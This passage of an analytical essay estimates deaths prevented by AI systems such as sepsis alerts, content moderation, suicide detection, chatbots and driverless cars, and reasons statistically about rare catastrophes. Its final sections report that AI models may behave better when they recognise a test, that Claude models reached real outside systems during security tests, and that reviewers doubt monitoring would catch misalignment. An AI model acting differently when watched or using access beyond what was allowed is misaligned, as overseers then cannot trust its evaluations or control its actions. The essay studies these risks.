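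The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill patients appeared in their records, which should remove some of this *selection by response*. They could not adjust for a doctor's private uncertainty or an overwhelmed ward. The bias can also run the other way, because doctors may respond fastest to patients who are obviously dying. Early antibiotics help in sepsis, so part of the 3.3 points is probably real. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "prospective multisite trial", but nobody assigned patients to quick or slow responses, and planning a study in advance doesn't make the two groups alike. The safer comparison includes every flagged patient, whether or not anyone responded, as the British stethoscope trial counted every patient at a practice.

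Epic's earlier sepsis model, a different product from its deterioration index, performed much worse when outsiders tested it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and that about seven of every eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). In one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

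Timing explains much of the gap between the model's advertised and actual performance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives its success rate as 87% over the whole hospital stay, but 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already treating. Such a model would look very effective in a study comparing patients whose alerts doctors confirmed quickly with those whose alerts they confirmed slowly. Doctors would promptly confirm alerts for patients already on antibiotics, and those patients would do better than the rest, so the software would get the credit for a decision the doctors had made without it.

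### Next to the randomised trials

The before-and-after reductions, 26% for CHARTWatch and 18% in New Jersey, fall between those in the two randomised trials that found fewer deaths. The death rate was 17% lower in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, the Taiwanese heart-trace trial, and 36% lower in the trial of software that reads nursing records. The New Jersey figure is less comparable because it is for odds of death and only for high-risk patients.

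Before-and-after studies look optimistic compared with the trials as a whole, most of which found no clear effect on deaths. For sepsis, there is little randomised evidence to compare them with. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened to patients or their care in practice, and only one of the three was randomised. In that trial, in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

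Part of the gap between before-and-after studies and randomised trials may come from which results hospitals publish. Researchers usually register a randomised trial in advance and are expected to report it whatever it finds, but a hospital whose death rate did not move has little reason to write a paper. If 20 hospitals, each with 500 high-risk patients a year and a true death rate of 20%, installed software that does nothing, about three would see mortality fall by 2.5 points or more the following year by chance, and those three would be the most likely to publish.

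## Deaths prevented by content moderation and crisis detection

A social media company rarely learns whether the people who wrote or saw a post are still alive, whereas a hospital knows which of its patients died, even when it can't explain a drop in deaths. The company counts its own actions instead, and estimating lives saved from those counts requires assumptions that outsiders can seldom check.

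### What platforms count

The simplest measure of content moderation is the number of items removed, but that number can rise because moderation has improved, because people are posting more hateful material, or because the company has widened its rules. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports that under a German law requiring prompt removals, users filed nearly half a million reports with Twitter in 2018, and the company took down at least 50,000 tweets. We can't tell from those numbers alone whether Germans saw less hate.

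Platforms also publish a *proactive rate*, the share of items they acted on that they found before any user reported them. For hate speech in the third quarter of 2019, this was about 81% on Facebook and 44% on Instagram. The rate leaves out items that nobody caught. If a site has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100, of which its software found 80 and users reported 20, the proactive rate is 80% even though 900 posts stay up.

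*Prevalence* is more useful than a count of removals because it measures what people see. Reviewers check a random sample of views and estimate how many were of content that breaks the rules. In 2020 Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Prevalence also captures delay, which removal counts miss because they include posts taken down after most of their audience has seen them. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that slow removals did not reduce how much illegal content people saw.

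Companies compile all these figures themselves. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) notes that Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints about illegal content.

Even an accurate prevalence figure does not show how many deaths moderation prevented. A removal saves a life only if the post would have pushed a later viewer, or someone they influenced, towards violence or suicide, and that viewer did not find similar material elsewhere. Suppose a platform removes a million posts that would each have had another thousand views. If one view in a billion leads to a death, the removals save one life, and if one in ten million does, they save 100. Nobody has measured that rate, and it must be far higher for a call to attack a particular village than for an insult.

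### The arithmetic of crisis alerts

Crisis detection involves fewer steps, because the person who writes the post is usually the person at risk. It is difficult because very few of the people who post die by suicide. The numbers below are invented, except for the suicide rate, which is typical of a rich country.

A hypothetical platform has 100 million users, of whom 12 per 100,000 die by suicide each year. Its software checks every user daily. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags four in five of the people who would otherwise die that day. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then decide which cases to pass to the emergency services.

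| Step | Assumption | People per day |
|---|---|---|
| Would die by suicide | 12 per 100,000 a year | 33 |
| Of these, flagged | 80% sensitivity | 26 |
| Others flagged | 99.9% specificity | 100,000 |
| True cases that reviewers pass on | half | 13 |
| Other cases that reviewers pass on | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| True cases that responders reach in time | half | 6.6 |
| Deaths prevented | 1 in 5 of those reached | 1.3 |

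The platform saves about 480 lives a year, or 4% of the 12,000 users who would have died.

Software that sounds very accurate can still produce about 3,800 false alerts for each person it correctly flags. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one user in 3.8 million each day, instead of one in 1,000. Many of the 100,000 people it wrongly flags each day would still be in real distress, and some would benefit from help even though they were not about to die.

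The last two assumptions in the table matter as much as the software's accuracy, but much less is known about them. If responders reached only a quarter of the true cases in time, and contact prevented a death in only one case in 20, the yearly total would fall from 480 lives to 60 with the same software. Someone an ambulance crew reaches today may die by suicide next month, so a proper count would require following people for at least a year.

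An 80% sensitivity is generous too, since many people who die by suicide post nothing about it beforehand.

### Facebook's suicide-detection programme

Facebook announced its detection software in November 2017, after people had broadcast suicides on its new live video service. The software looks for patterns in posts and live videos. A trained reviewer then decides whether the person seems to be at risk and, if so, usually shows them helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend (Facebook, 2018). The company calls the local authorities only when it thinks the danger may be imminent. Its published counts cover these calls but leave out the milder responses, which must be much more common.

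Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit the person, during the previous month. The total was over 1,000 by September 2018, and a figure of 3,500 was circulating two months later. At about 100 checks a month, the total could not have risen that fast, so the 3,500 probably included something that the earlier count left out. The first two figures cover only cases that the software found. Meta's figure of more than 19,000 for 2025 covers any post the company learned of, including those that users reported, so the increase doesn't measure how much more the software is finding.

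Facebook's 2017 announcement also contains the closest thing to a published evaluation. It reports that cases the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. Speed is a reasonable proxy for deaths prevented, because minutes matter once somebody has started a suicide attempt, but its value as a proxy depends on how often responders then arrived in time.

MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that Facebook had refused to share the system's accuracy rate or say how many of the 3,500 checks turned out to be real emergencies. Mason Marks, a health law scholar, criticized this and wanted the company to study unintended consequences as well. Eight years later, Meta still releases only the number of referrals, not how many of those people were in danger when help arrived, how many died anyway, or how many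 died in the following year.

Some police forces do report outcomes. Police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh credit Meta's alerts with helping to save 3,011 lives between January 2023 and May 2026, according to Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026). In the case that prompted the article, officers reached a 25-year-old man within eight minutes and found him in critical condition. He recovered in hospital, and the alert plausibly saved him.

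The total of 3,011 is harder to believe. It comes to about 880 lives a year, in a state where India's crime records bureau counted roughly 8,200 suicides in 2022. If all 880 people would otherwise have died, the alerts are preventing about a tenth of the state's suicides. An effect that large should show up in a comparison with neighbouring states before and after 2022, when the scheme began. But most people who attempt suicide survive. The World Health Organization estimates that there are more than 20 attempts for each death, and at one death in 20 attempts, the alerts would have saved about 150 lives in total. People in the man's condition are at much higher risk than that, but the police do not say how many of the others were in that condition.

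Facebook's rollout of its suicide-detection software created a possible comparison group. Fortune (2017) reported that the company would eventually use the software everywhere except the European Union, because of unspecified sensitivities. Researchers could in principle compare suicide trends inside and outside the EU, but the effect would be too small to detect. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide. If one in ten of Meta's 19,000 referrals saved a life, that total would be about 0.3% lower, and national suicide rates often change by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

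### German hate crimes after a removal law

The study by Jiménez Durán and colleagues is one of the few to compare violence with an estimate of what would have happened under weaker moderation. It examines Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017. From January 2018, large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly.

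The three economists reasoned that if moderation reduces violence, attacks on refugees should have fallen most in places where people had been seeing the most anti-refugee content. They measured this exposure by the share of local people who followed the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. Their data on attacks came from 10,080 incidents recorded by the Amadeu Antonio Foundation, a German non-profit. They used the same difference-in-differences method as for hospital wards, but compared towns. Attacks fell by a further 1% for each *standard deviation* of extra exposure, which is roughly the typical gap between a town's exposure and the average.

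There are good reasons to think that the law caused this fall. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in more and less exposed towns. The number of refugees in Germany was also nearly constant by then, so the end of the refugee crisis does not explain the timing. Finally, attacks fell more where AfD Facebook use was higher, but towns with more AfD voters had relatively more attacks after the law. If some other event had calmed right-wing areas in general, those towns would have had relatively fewer.

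The 1% probably understates the effect. The economists transformed the attack counts with a function that behaves like a logarithm when counts are large, so they read the result as a percentage. But the average town had far fewer than one attack per quarter, and at such small counts the function returns roughly the count itself. The estimated fall of 0.009 is therefore about 7% of the average of 0.12 before the law. Across Germany's roughly 4,470 municipalities, that would be 40 fewer attacks a quarter, or 160 a year, if the average town had about one standard deviation of exposure and towns with none were unaffected.

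A second method gave a similar order of magnitude. Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose combined hate crime rate had tracked Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds per year than the mix. This result is less secure because it only just passes the usual test for chance, and Lithuania, with under 3 million people, makes up 55% of the mix. They found much the same result without Lithuania.

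None of this shows that the law saved lives. In an earlier set of 3,335 incidents from the same foundation, two thirds were property damage, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. The NetzDG study found reductions in every category except arson, which is rare but probably among the most likely to kill. If one in 1,000 of the 250 crimes avoided each year would have been fatal, the law saved one life every four years. If it was one in 100, the law saved two or three a year. The economists also checked homicides, which they assumed the law should not affect, and found no clear change. Two or three fewer deaths a year would be too few to detect among Germany's hundreds of homicides.

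The study also tests a law, and platforms responded to it with a mix of software, human reviewers and user reports. Fear of removal may also have changed what people wrote. Tweets about refugees by the most hostile users became 19% less toxic on a standard automated scale, but the sample contained only tweets that had survived moderation. Attacks by several people fell twice as much as attacks by one person, and attitudes to refugees did not improve in surveys. The law may therefore have made attacks harder to organise without making people less hostile, but the economists could establish the number of attackers in only 9% of cases.

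### When Facebook stopped working

Technical failures offer another way to estimate what would happen without a platform. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, followed 4,466 German municipalities for 111 weeks from January 2015. Attacks on refugees rose when posts about refugees multiplied on the AfD's Facebook page, and rose more in places with more AfD Facebook users. Where the measure of such users was one standard deviation higher, about the difference between Bochum and Hannover, the rise in attacks from a quiet week to a heated one was larger by 35% of the average attack rate.

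The link between Facebook posts and attacks could simply mean that hostile places have both more attacks and more Facebook activity. So Müller and Schwarz looked at 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a particular week. Outages come from cable damage and faults at internet providers, so they are close to a random experiment. During these weeks the rate of attacks was 70% lower than average, and the link disappeared.

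The 70% figure is based on very few attacks. The whole dataset has 3,335 incidents in 495,726 municipality-weeks, so 313 typical municipality-weeks would contain about two. To check for coincidence, Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis with 500 sets of imaginary outages, and 97% of these gave a weaker result than the real ones. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

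The researchers had firmer data on eight nationwide outages of Facebook itself. At about 30 attacks a week, those eight weeks would normally have had around 240 attacks. The link between heated posts and attacks again disappeared in places with many AfD users. This is a little surprising, because Facebook outages usually last hours and the researchers counted attacks over the whole week.

An outage blocks everything on Facebook, including private messages that people might use to plan an attack and posts that might argue against it, whereas moderators remove a small fraction of posts. The outage study is therefore better evidence that Facebook can spread violence than that removing particular posts prevents it.

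### Wrongful removals, police visits and neglected languages

Platforms' figures count every removal, including mistaken ones, as an action against harm. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) notes that moderation may wrongly target people who describe their own experiences of racism, and that there has been no overall measure of how much removals distort discussion. Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that Germany fell from third to seventeenth place on an expert index of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020, though they can't tell whether the NetzDG was responsible. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead of deleting posts, because they think this would distort discussion less.

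These harms are mostly to speech, and a count of net lives saved would leave them out. Crisis alerts can cause deaths more directly, as when American police have killed people during wellness checks. On the invented platform above, responders would make about 36,500 visits a year to people who were not about to die. If one in 10,000 of these visits ended in a death, there would be about four deaths a year, a small number compared with 480 lives saved but a noticeable one compared with 60.

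Marks warned in 2018 that the system might discourage frank conversations about suicide on Facebook, and this effect could matter more than the police visits themselves. If some users hid their distress for fear of a visit, and suicides among the 100 million rose by 1% as a result, 120 more people would die each year. That is twice the benefit in the pessimistic case and a quarter of it in the optimistic one. No study of Facebook's users has measured this effect.

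Meta has accepted a similar trade-off in its newer alerts, which tell parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff review each conversation that the software flags and alert the parent even if the teenager's intention is unclear. This will identify more teenagers in danger, but it will also cause more false alarms and may stop some teenagers from confiding in the chatbot.

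The worst known failure of moderation was in Burmese, a language that Facebook barely covered. In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country. In 2018 United Nations investigators concluded that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred there, and Reuters reported that in early 2015 the company had only two people reviewing problem posts who could speak Burmese. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. Nobody can say how many Rohingya better moderation would have saved, because the army might have attacked anyway.

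A worldwide average can hide such a failure. Suppose 1% of a platform's views come from a country where 50 in every 10,000 views are of hate speech, compared with 10 in every 10,000 everywhere else. The global prevalence is then 10.4 per 10,000, and a reader of the company's report would see almost no sign of the problem there.

### Chatbots

Some people now tell a chatbot things they might once have posted online. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", Cyber Daily reported. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this would be 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. This figure shows how many people the chatbot could help or harm in a week, but not whether it helps or harms them.

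At the suicide rate used above, 800 million people would have about 96,000 suicides a year, or 1,850 a week, even if ChatGPT influenced no one. Some of those people would have talked to it shortly before they died, because people talk to it about all kinds of things. A death after such a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, unless the conversation shows how.

OpenAI also reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers and had reduced the answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In one test on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. Better answers are probably safer, but these figures measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's guidelines,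 and nobody has yet shown how following them more closely affects deaths.

Some users credit chatbots with saving their lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Such reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't be converted into a number of deaths prevented. Applying 3% to ChatGPT's 800 million users would give an implausible 24 million lives saved, more than 30 times the number of people who die by suicide worldwide in a year. Many of the students would have survived without Replika, either because they would not have attempted suicide or because they would have survived the attempt. The survey also could not include users who had died by suicide despite using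 the chatbot.

Lawsuits have the reverse problem, since they start from deaths and other harms. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Not all the deaths blamed on ChatGPT are suicides. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

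The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, one over a death and two over mental health harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states' complaints shared long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight. Most bereaved families never sue, and some may not know that the person had been using a chatbot.

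A lawsuit can bring out the full record of a conversation, which may make it possible to judge whether that one death can be attributed to the chatbot. If a chatbot discouraged a teenager from confiding in his parents, engineers need to know, even if it has helped many other people.

Suppose ChatGPT prevented 1,000 suicides a year and caused 300. Lawyers would find some of the 300, along with deaths that families sincerely but wrongly blamed on the chatbot. Interviews with users would identify some of the 1,000 people it saved, but also many who would have lived anyway. There would still be many lawsuits and grateful users if it had prevented 300 suicides and caused 1,000, so their existence doesn't show whether it prevents more suicides than it causes.

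Trials of chatbots have so far measured symptoms. The best-known, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025), assigned 210 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved more in the chatbot group. But even if the participants had been ten times as likely as the general population to die by suicide, only about 0.02 deaths would have been expected during the trial, too few to detect an effect on deaths.

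### What would give a net figure

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial too large for any hospital. It could randomly give users one of two versions of a crisis feature, both acceptable to clinicians, and have a trusted outside body match the users to national death records. If 12 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year, detecting a 10% reduction with 80% power would take about 12.4 million users in each group for a year. The two groups together would be about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

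A trial among people who have shown signs of suicidal thinking could be much smaller. If they die by suicide at ten times the usual rate, about 294,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in suicides. OpenAI identifies 1.2 million such people in a single week, about twice the number needed for a trial with two groups.

Matching users to death records would be incomplete because many users don't give their real names. The missing deaths would be spread evenly over both groups, so they would not bias the comparison, but the trial would need about three times as many people if a third of users could be matched. Privacy is the bigger obstacle. Users would have to trust that the company would not learn who had died and that the matching body would not learn what users had written.

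No ethics committee would let Meta randomly ignore people in imminent danger. Linking death records to past referrals would at least show how many of the 19,000 people died within a year. Comparing them with users who were never referred would make the program appear to cause suicides, because reviewers refer the people who seem to be in most danger. The same selection by response occurs with sepsis alerts, but there it biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

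Differences between reviewers could allow a fairer comparison. Some reviewers are presumably more willing than others to call the emergency services. If posts are assigned to reviewers more or less at random, the people whose posts went to each group should be otherwise alike, and any difference in their later death rates would be due to the extra referrals. Such a study would not delay anyone's help, and its results would reflect deaths caused by police visits as well as deaths prevented. It would miss people who had stopped posting for fear of a visit.

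## Rare catastrophes that a good record cannot rule out

Suppose a large trial has confirmed that a system saves 100 lives every year, but the system also has a small yearly chance, p, of a failure that kills 10,000 people. The failure then kills an average of 10,000 × p people a year, so the system takes as many lives as it saves when p is 1%.

The system's record would probably look the same whether p, the annual chance of the failure, was above or below the break-even point. At a p of 3%, the system would cause 200 more deaths a year than it prevented, on average, yet it would have a 74% chance of getting through its first ten years without the failure. A count of deaths over ten years without the failure would show 1,000 lives saved.

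The formula for death-free miles also applies to years. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, an observer needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or about 298 years without the failure. At the same confidence level, ten years without it rule out only values of p above 26%. If p were 26%, the system would kill an average of 2,600 people a year. The 298 years would have to be independent years of the same system in the same conditions, and no software product will have such a record.

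### Many copies, one year

A company with 10,000 cars can collect 10,000 years of evidence in a single year about faults that occur at random on one car at a time, such as sensor failures, because each car separately tests how the software copes. But it gets only one year of evidence about failures that could affect the whole fleet at once, such as those from a bad update or a date that the software can't handle.

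On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of main roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at 80 to 100 and explains that when the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, each followed its "minimal risk" routine and stopped where it was. Several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because the emergency button brought no help.

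The police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Five months later Baidu had still not published the cause, so the lost connection is the press's explanation.

Stopping is reasonable when one driverless car can't work out how to proceed, and a hundred stops in one night are not necessarily more dangerous than a hundred spread over a year. If each stop had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody, the average number of deaths would be the same. That average rises when the stops make one another worse, for example by blocking every route to a hospital. Clustered stops also make the safety record less informative, because a year without a night of mass stops is likely whether such nights come every five years or every fifty.

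Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) reports that Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder, said in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Understanding AI, the Chinese government doesn't release crash data. But even if the figure is true, a single crash could change it. By mid-2026, Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a human driver. At the American death rate, human drivers would have had 1.6 deaths over that distance. If a bus had hit one of the stopped cars in Wuhan and killed five people, Apollo Go's death rate would have been at least three times the American one.

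A shared failure can also stop a system's benefits. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months after the Wuhan failure. If the cars were saving lives, the suspension led to deaths they would have prevented.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 had a similar effect on Waymo's cars, though the trigger came from outside the company. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. With lights out across the city, so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. Millions of miles of ordinary driving would not have exposed this weakness, because the requests normally arrive a few at a time. China has since drafted a mandatory standard that requires a driverless car to handle a lost connection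 or absent remote staff by itself.

Recalls show how widely a single fault can spread. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The repair reached the fleet as easily as the fault had, which is an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be corrected with one update.

Hacking is the hardest shared failure to judge from a record, because an attacker chooses the moment. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, though nobody had been hurt. An attacker who found such a flaw might well wait until the fleet was bigger, and the fleet's record would stay perfect until then.

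### The 737 MAX before and after its second crash

Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same fault, but the trigger occurred in one plane at a time. A program called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor gave a false reading. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

A rough calculation with round numbers shows how little regulators could learn from the number of crashes. Suppose a sound airliner has one fatal crash in 5 million flights and a plane with a serious design fault has one in 250,000. Suppose also that 1 new design in 100 has such a fault, that the Indonesian crash came after 200,000 flights, and that the Ethiopian one came after 500,000.

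| Record | Probability of a serious design fault |
|---|---|
| 200,000 flights, no crash | 0.5% |
| 200,000 flights, one crash | 9% |
| 500,000 flights, two crashes | 38% |

Just before the Boeing 737 MAX crash in Indonesia, a statistician would have called the plane almost certainly safe. Even after the second crash, in Ethiopia, the number of crashes alone still made bad luck the more likely explanation. Regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second crash because satellite tracking and the wreckage pointed to the same mechanism as in Indonesia.

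They had known about the mechanism for four months. After the Indonesian crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis, which a committee of the House of Representatives published in December 2019, estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

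That alarming estimate was probably still far too low. It was based on 4,800 planes flying for 45 years, so it amounted to about 7 crashes per 100,000 plane-years. Roughly 300 planes flew during the four and a half months between the two crashes, or about 110 plane-years. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of another crash in that time was less than 1%.

### Averages that run low

So far we have assumed that the failure causes exactly 10,000 deaths. Real failures vary in size, and the average size of those seen so far can be badly misleading. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few of the largest events make up much of the total. In this invented example, each size of failure is roughly a tenth as common as the one before it.

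| Deaths in the failure | Share of failures | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0 |

The true average is 4.6 deaths per failure. A typical batch of 100 failures would include 90 that kill one person, nine that kill 10 and one that kills 100, for an average of 2.8. About 86% of batches would have an average below 4.6. The other 14% would have an average that is too high, sometimes far too high, since one failure with 10,000 deaths raises its batch's average above 100. Over many batches, the sample average approaches the true average, but an observer with only one batch will usually underestimate the danger.

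Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied two thousand years of wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016) and estimated that the true average death toll of a war is probably at least three times the average in the historical record.

Many losses have a physical limit, which can make the sample average more reliable. If no failure in the table could kill more than 100 people, the true average would be 2.8, and the average of a typical batch would be close to that. Cirillo and Taleb accept that there is always some limit, since no war can kill more people than are alive, and use it in their calculation. A limit helps a great deal when it is close to the losses already seen, but it helps little when it is far above anything on record.

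The invented fleet of driverless cars, which saves 7 lives per billion miles, would have to drive about 14 billion miles a year to save 100 lives a year. If each car drove 60,000 miles a year, that would take about 240,000 cars, so a failure that killed 10,000 people would require about one car in 24 to kill somebody. A lost connection that makes the cars stop could hardly do that, but an attacker who controlled the steering might. Enlarging the fleet would not change the break-even chance of such a failure if the savings and the worst loss grew in proportion.

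### Evidence that can stand in for a record

When a record can't rule out a catastrophe, engineers have to argue that p is small or that the loss is limited, and any such argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how much this matters in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an analysis puts p at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong and p is really 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the chance of a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 20%, the overall probability is about 2%, and the system in the opening example no longer breaks even.

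A second argument that a system is safe helps only if it doesn't share an assumption with the first. If a failure requires both a loss of control and a broken safety monitor, each with a 1% chance, the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 when the two are independent, but it might be close to 1 in 100 if the same bad update could cause both.

*Hazard analysis* means listing the ways a system could fail and tracing the consequences of each. It works well for simple parts whose failures engineers understand. The main problem with Boeing's analysis of MCAS was its assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and counter it within seconds, which neither crew managed. The method is weakest for failures that nobody has thought to list, and a neural network may have many of these.

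A stress test creates the bad conditions on purpose. For example, Baidu could have cut the cloud connection to a hundred cars on closed roads before relying on that connection in a city. Such a test can replace decades of waiting for one particular scenario, but it gives no evidence about scenarios the testers did not choose. AI models are also harder to test because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists this among its limitations.

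Limiting a system's scale or connections doesn't require an estimate of p. A fleet of 100 cars can't kill 10,000 people, and software with no link to the outside can't receive a hostile command through one. Such limits are the most trustworthy of the substitutes while they hold, but they can fail unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

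The same investigation shows that a clean record depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the AI also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Expert estimates are the last resort. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. These estimates differ eightfold, which is too far apart to show whether the risk is above or below 1%. They are more useful for choosing which dangers to investigate.

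### A low risk rating and the reasons for it

An argument that a system lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe resembles a physical limit on losses. It is now the main reason for thinking that the most advanced AI models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. The previous report, covering the period up to February, rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that if it has, its safeguards would probably stop some of the harm.

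METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

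The doubt about detection is the more serious finding, because a method that would report a low risk whether or not the risk was low provides little evidence that it is. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also reports "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" report reduces the observer's estimate only to 14%. If it made that mistake just 5% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

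Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

An argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe also goes out of date as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted a similar argument, which also relied on experience with earlier models. In June 2026, METR ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do, so its judgement that the model probably could not fully automate weeks-long research projects rested partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

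In November METR still agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

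Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the field has no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even over a period of months. If so, an expert who calls the risk "low" is judging current models, and would need new evidence to say the same of the next generation.

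### Small chances against steady savings

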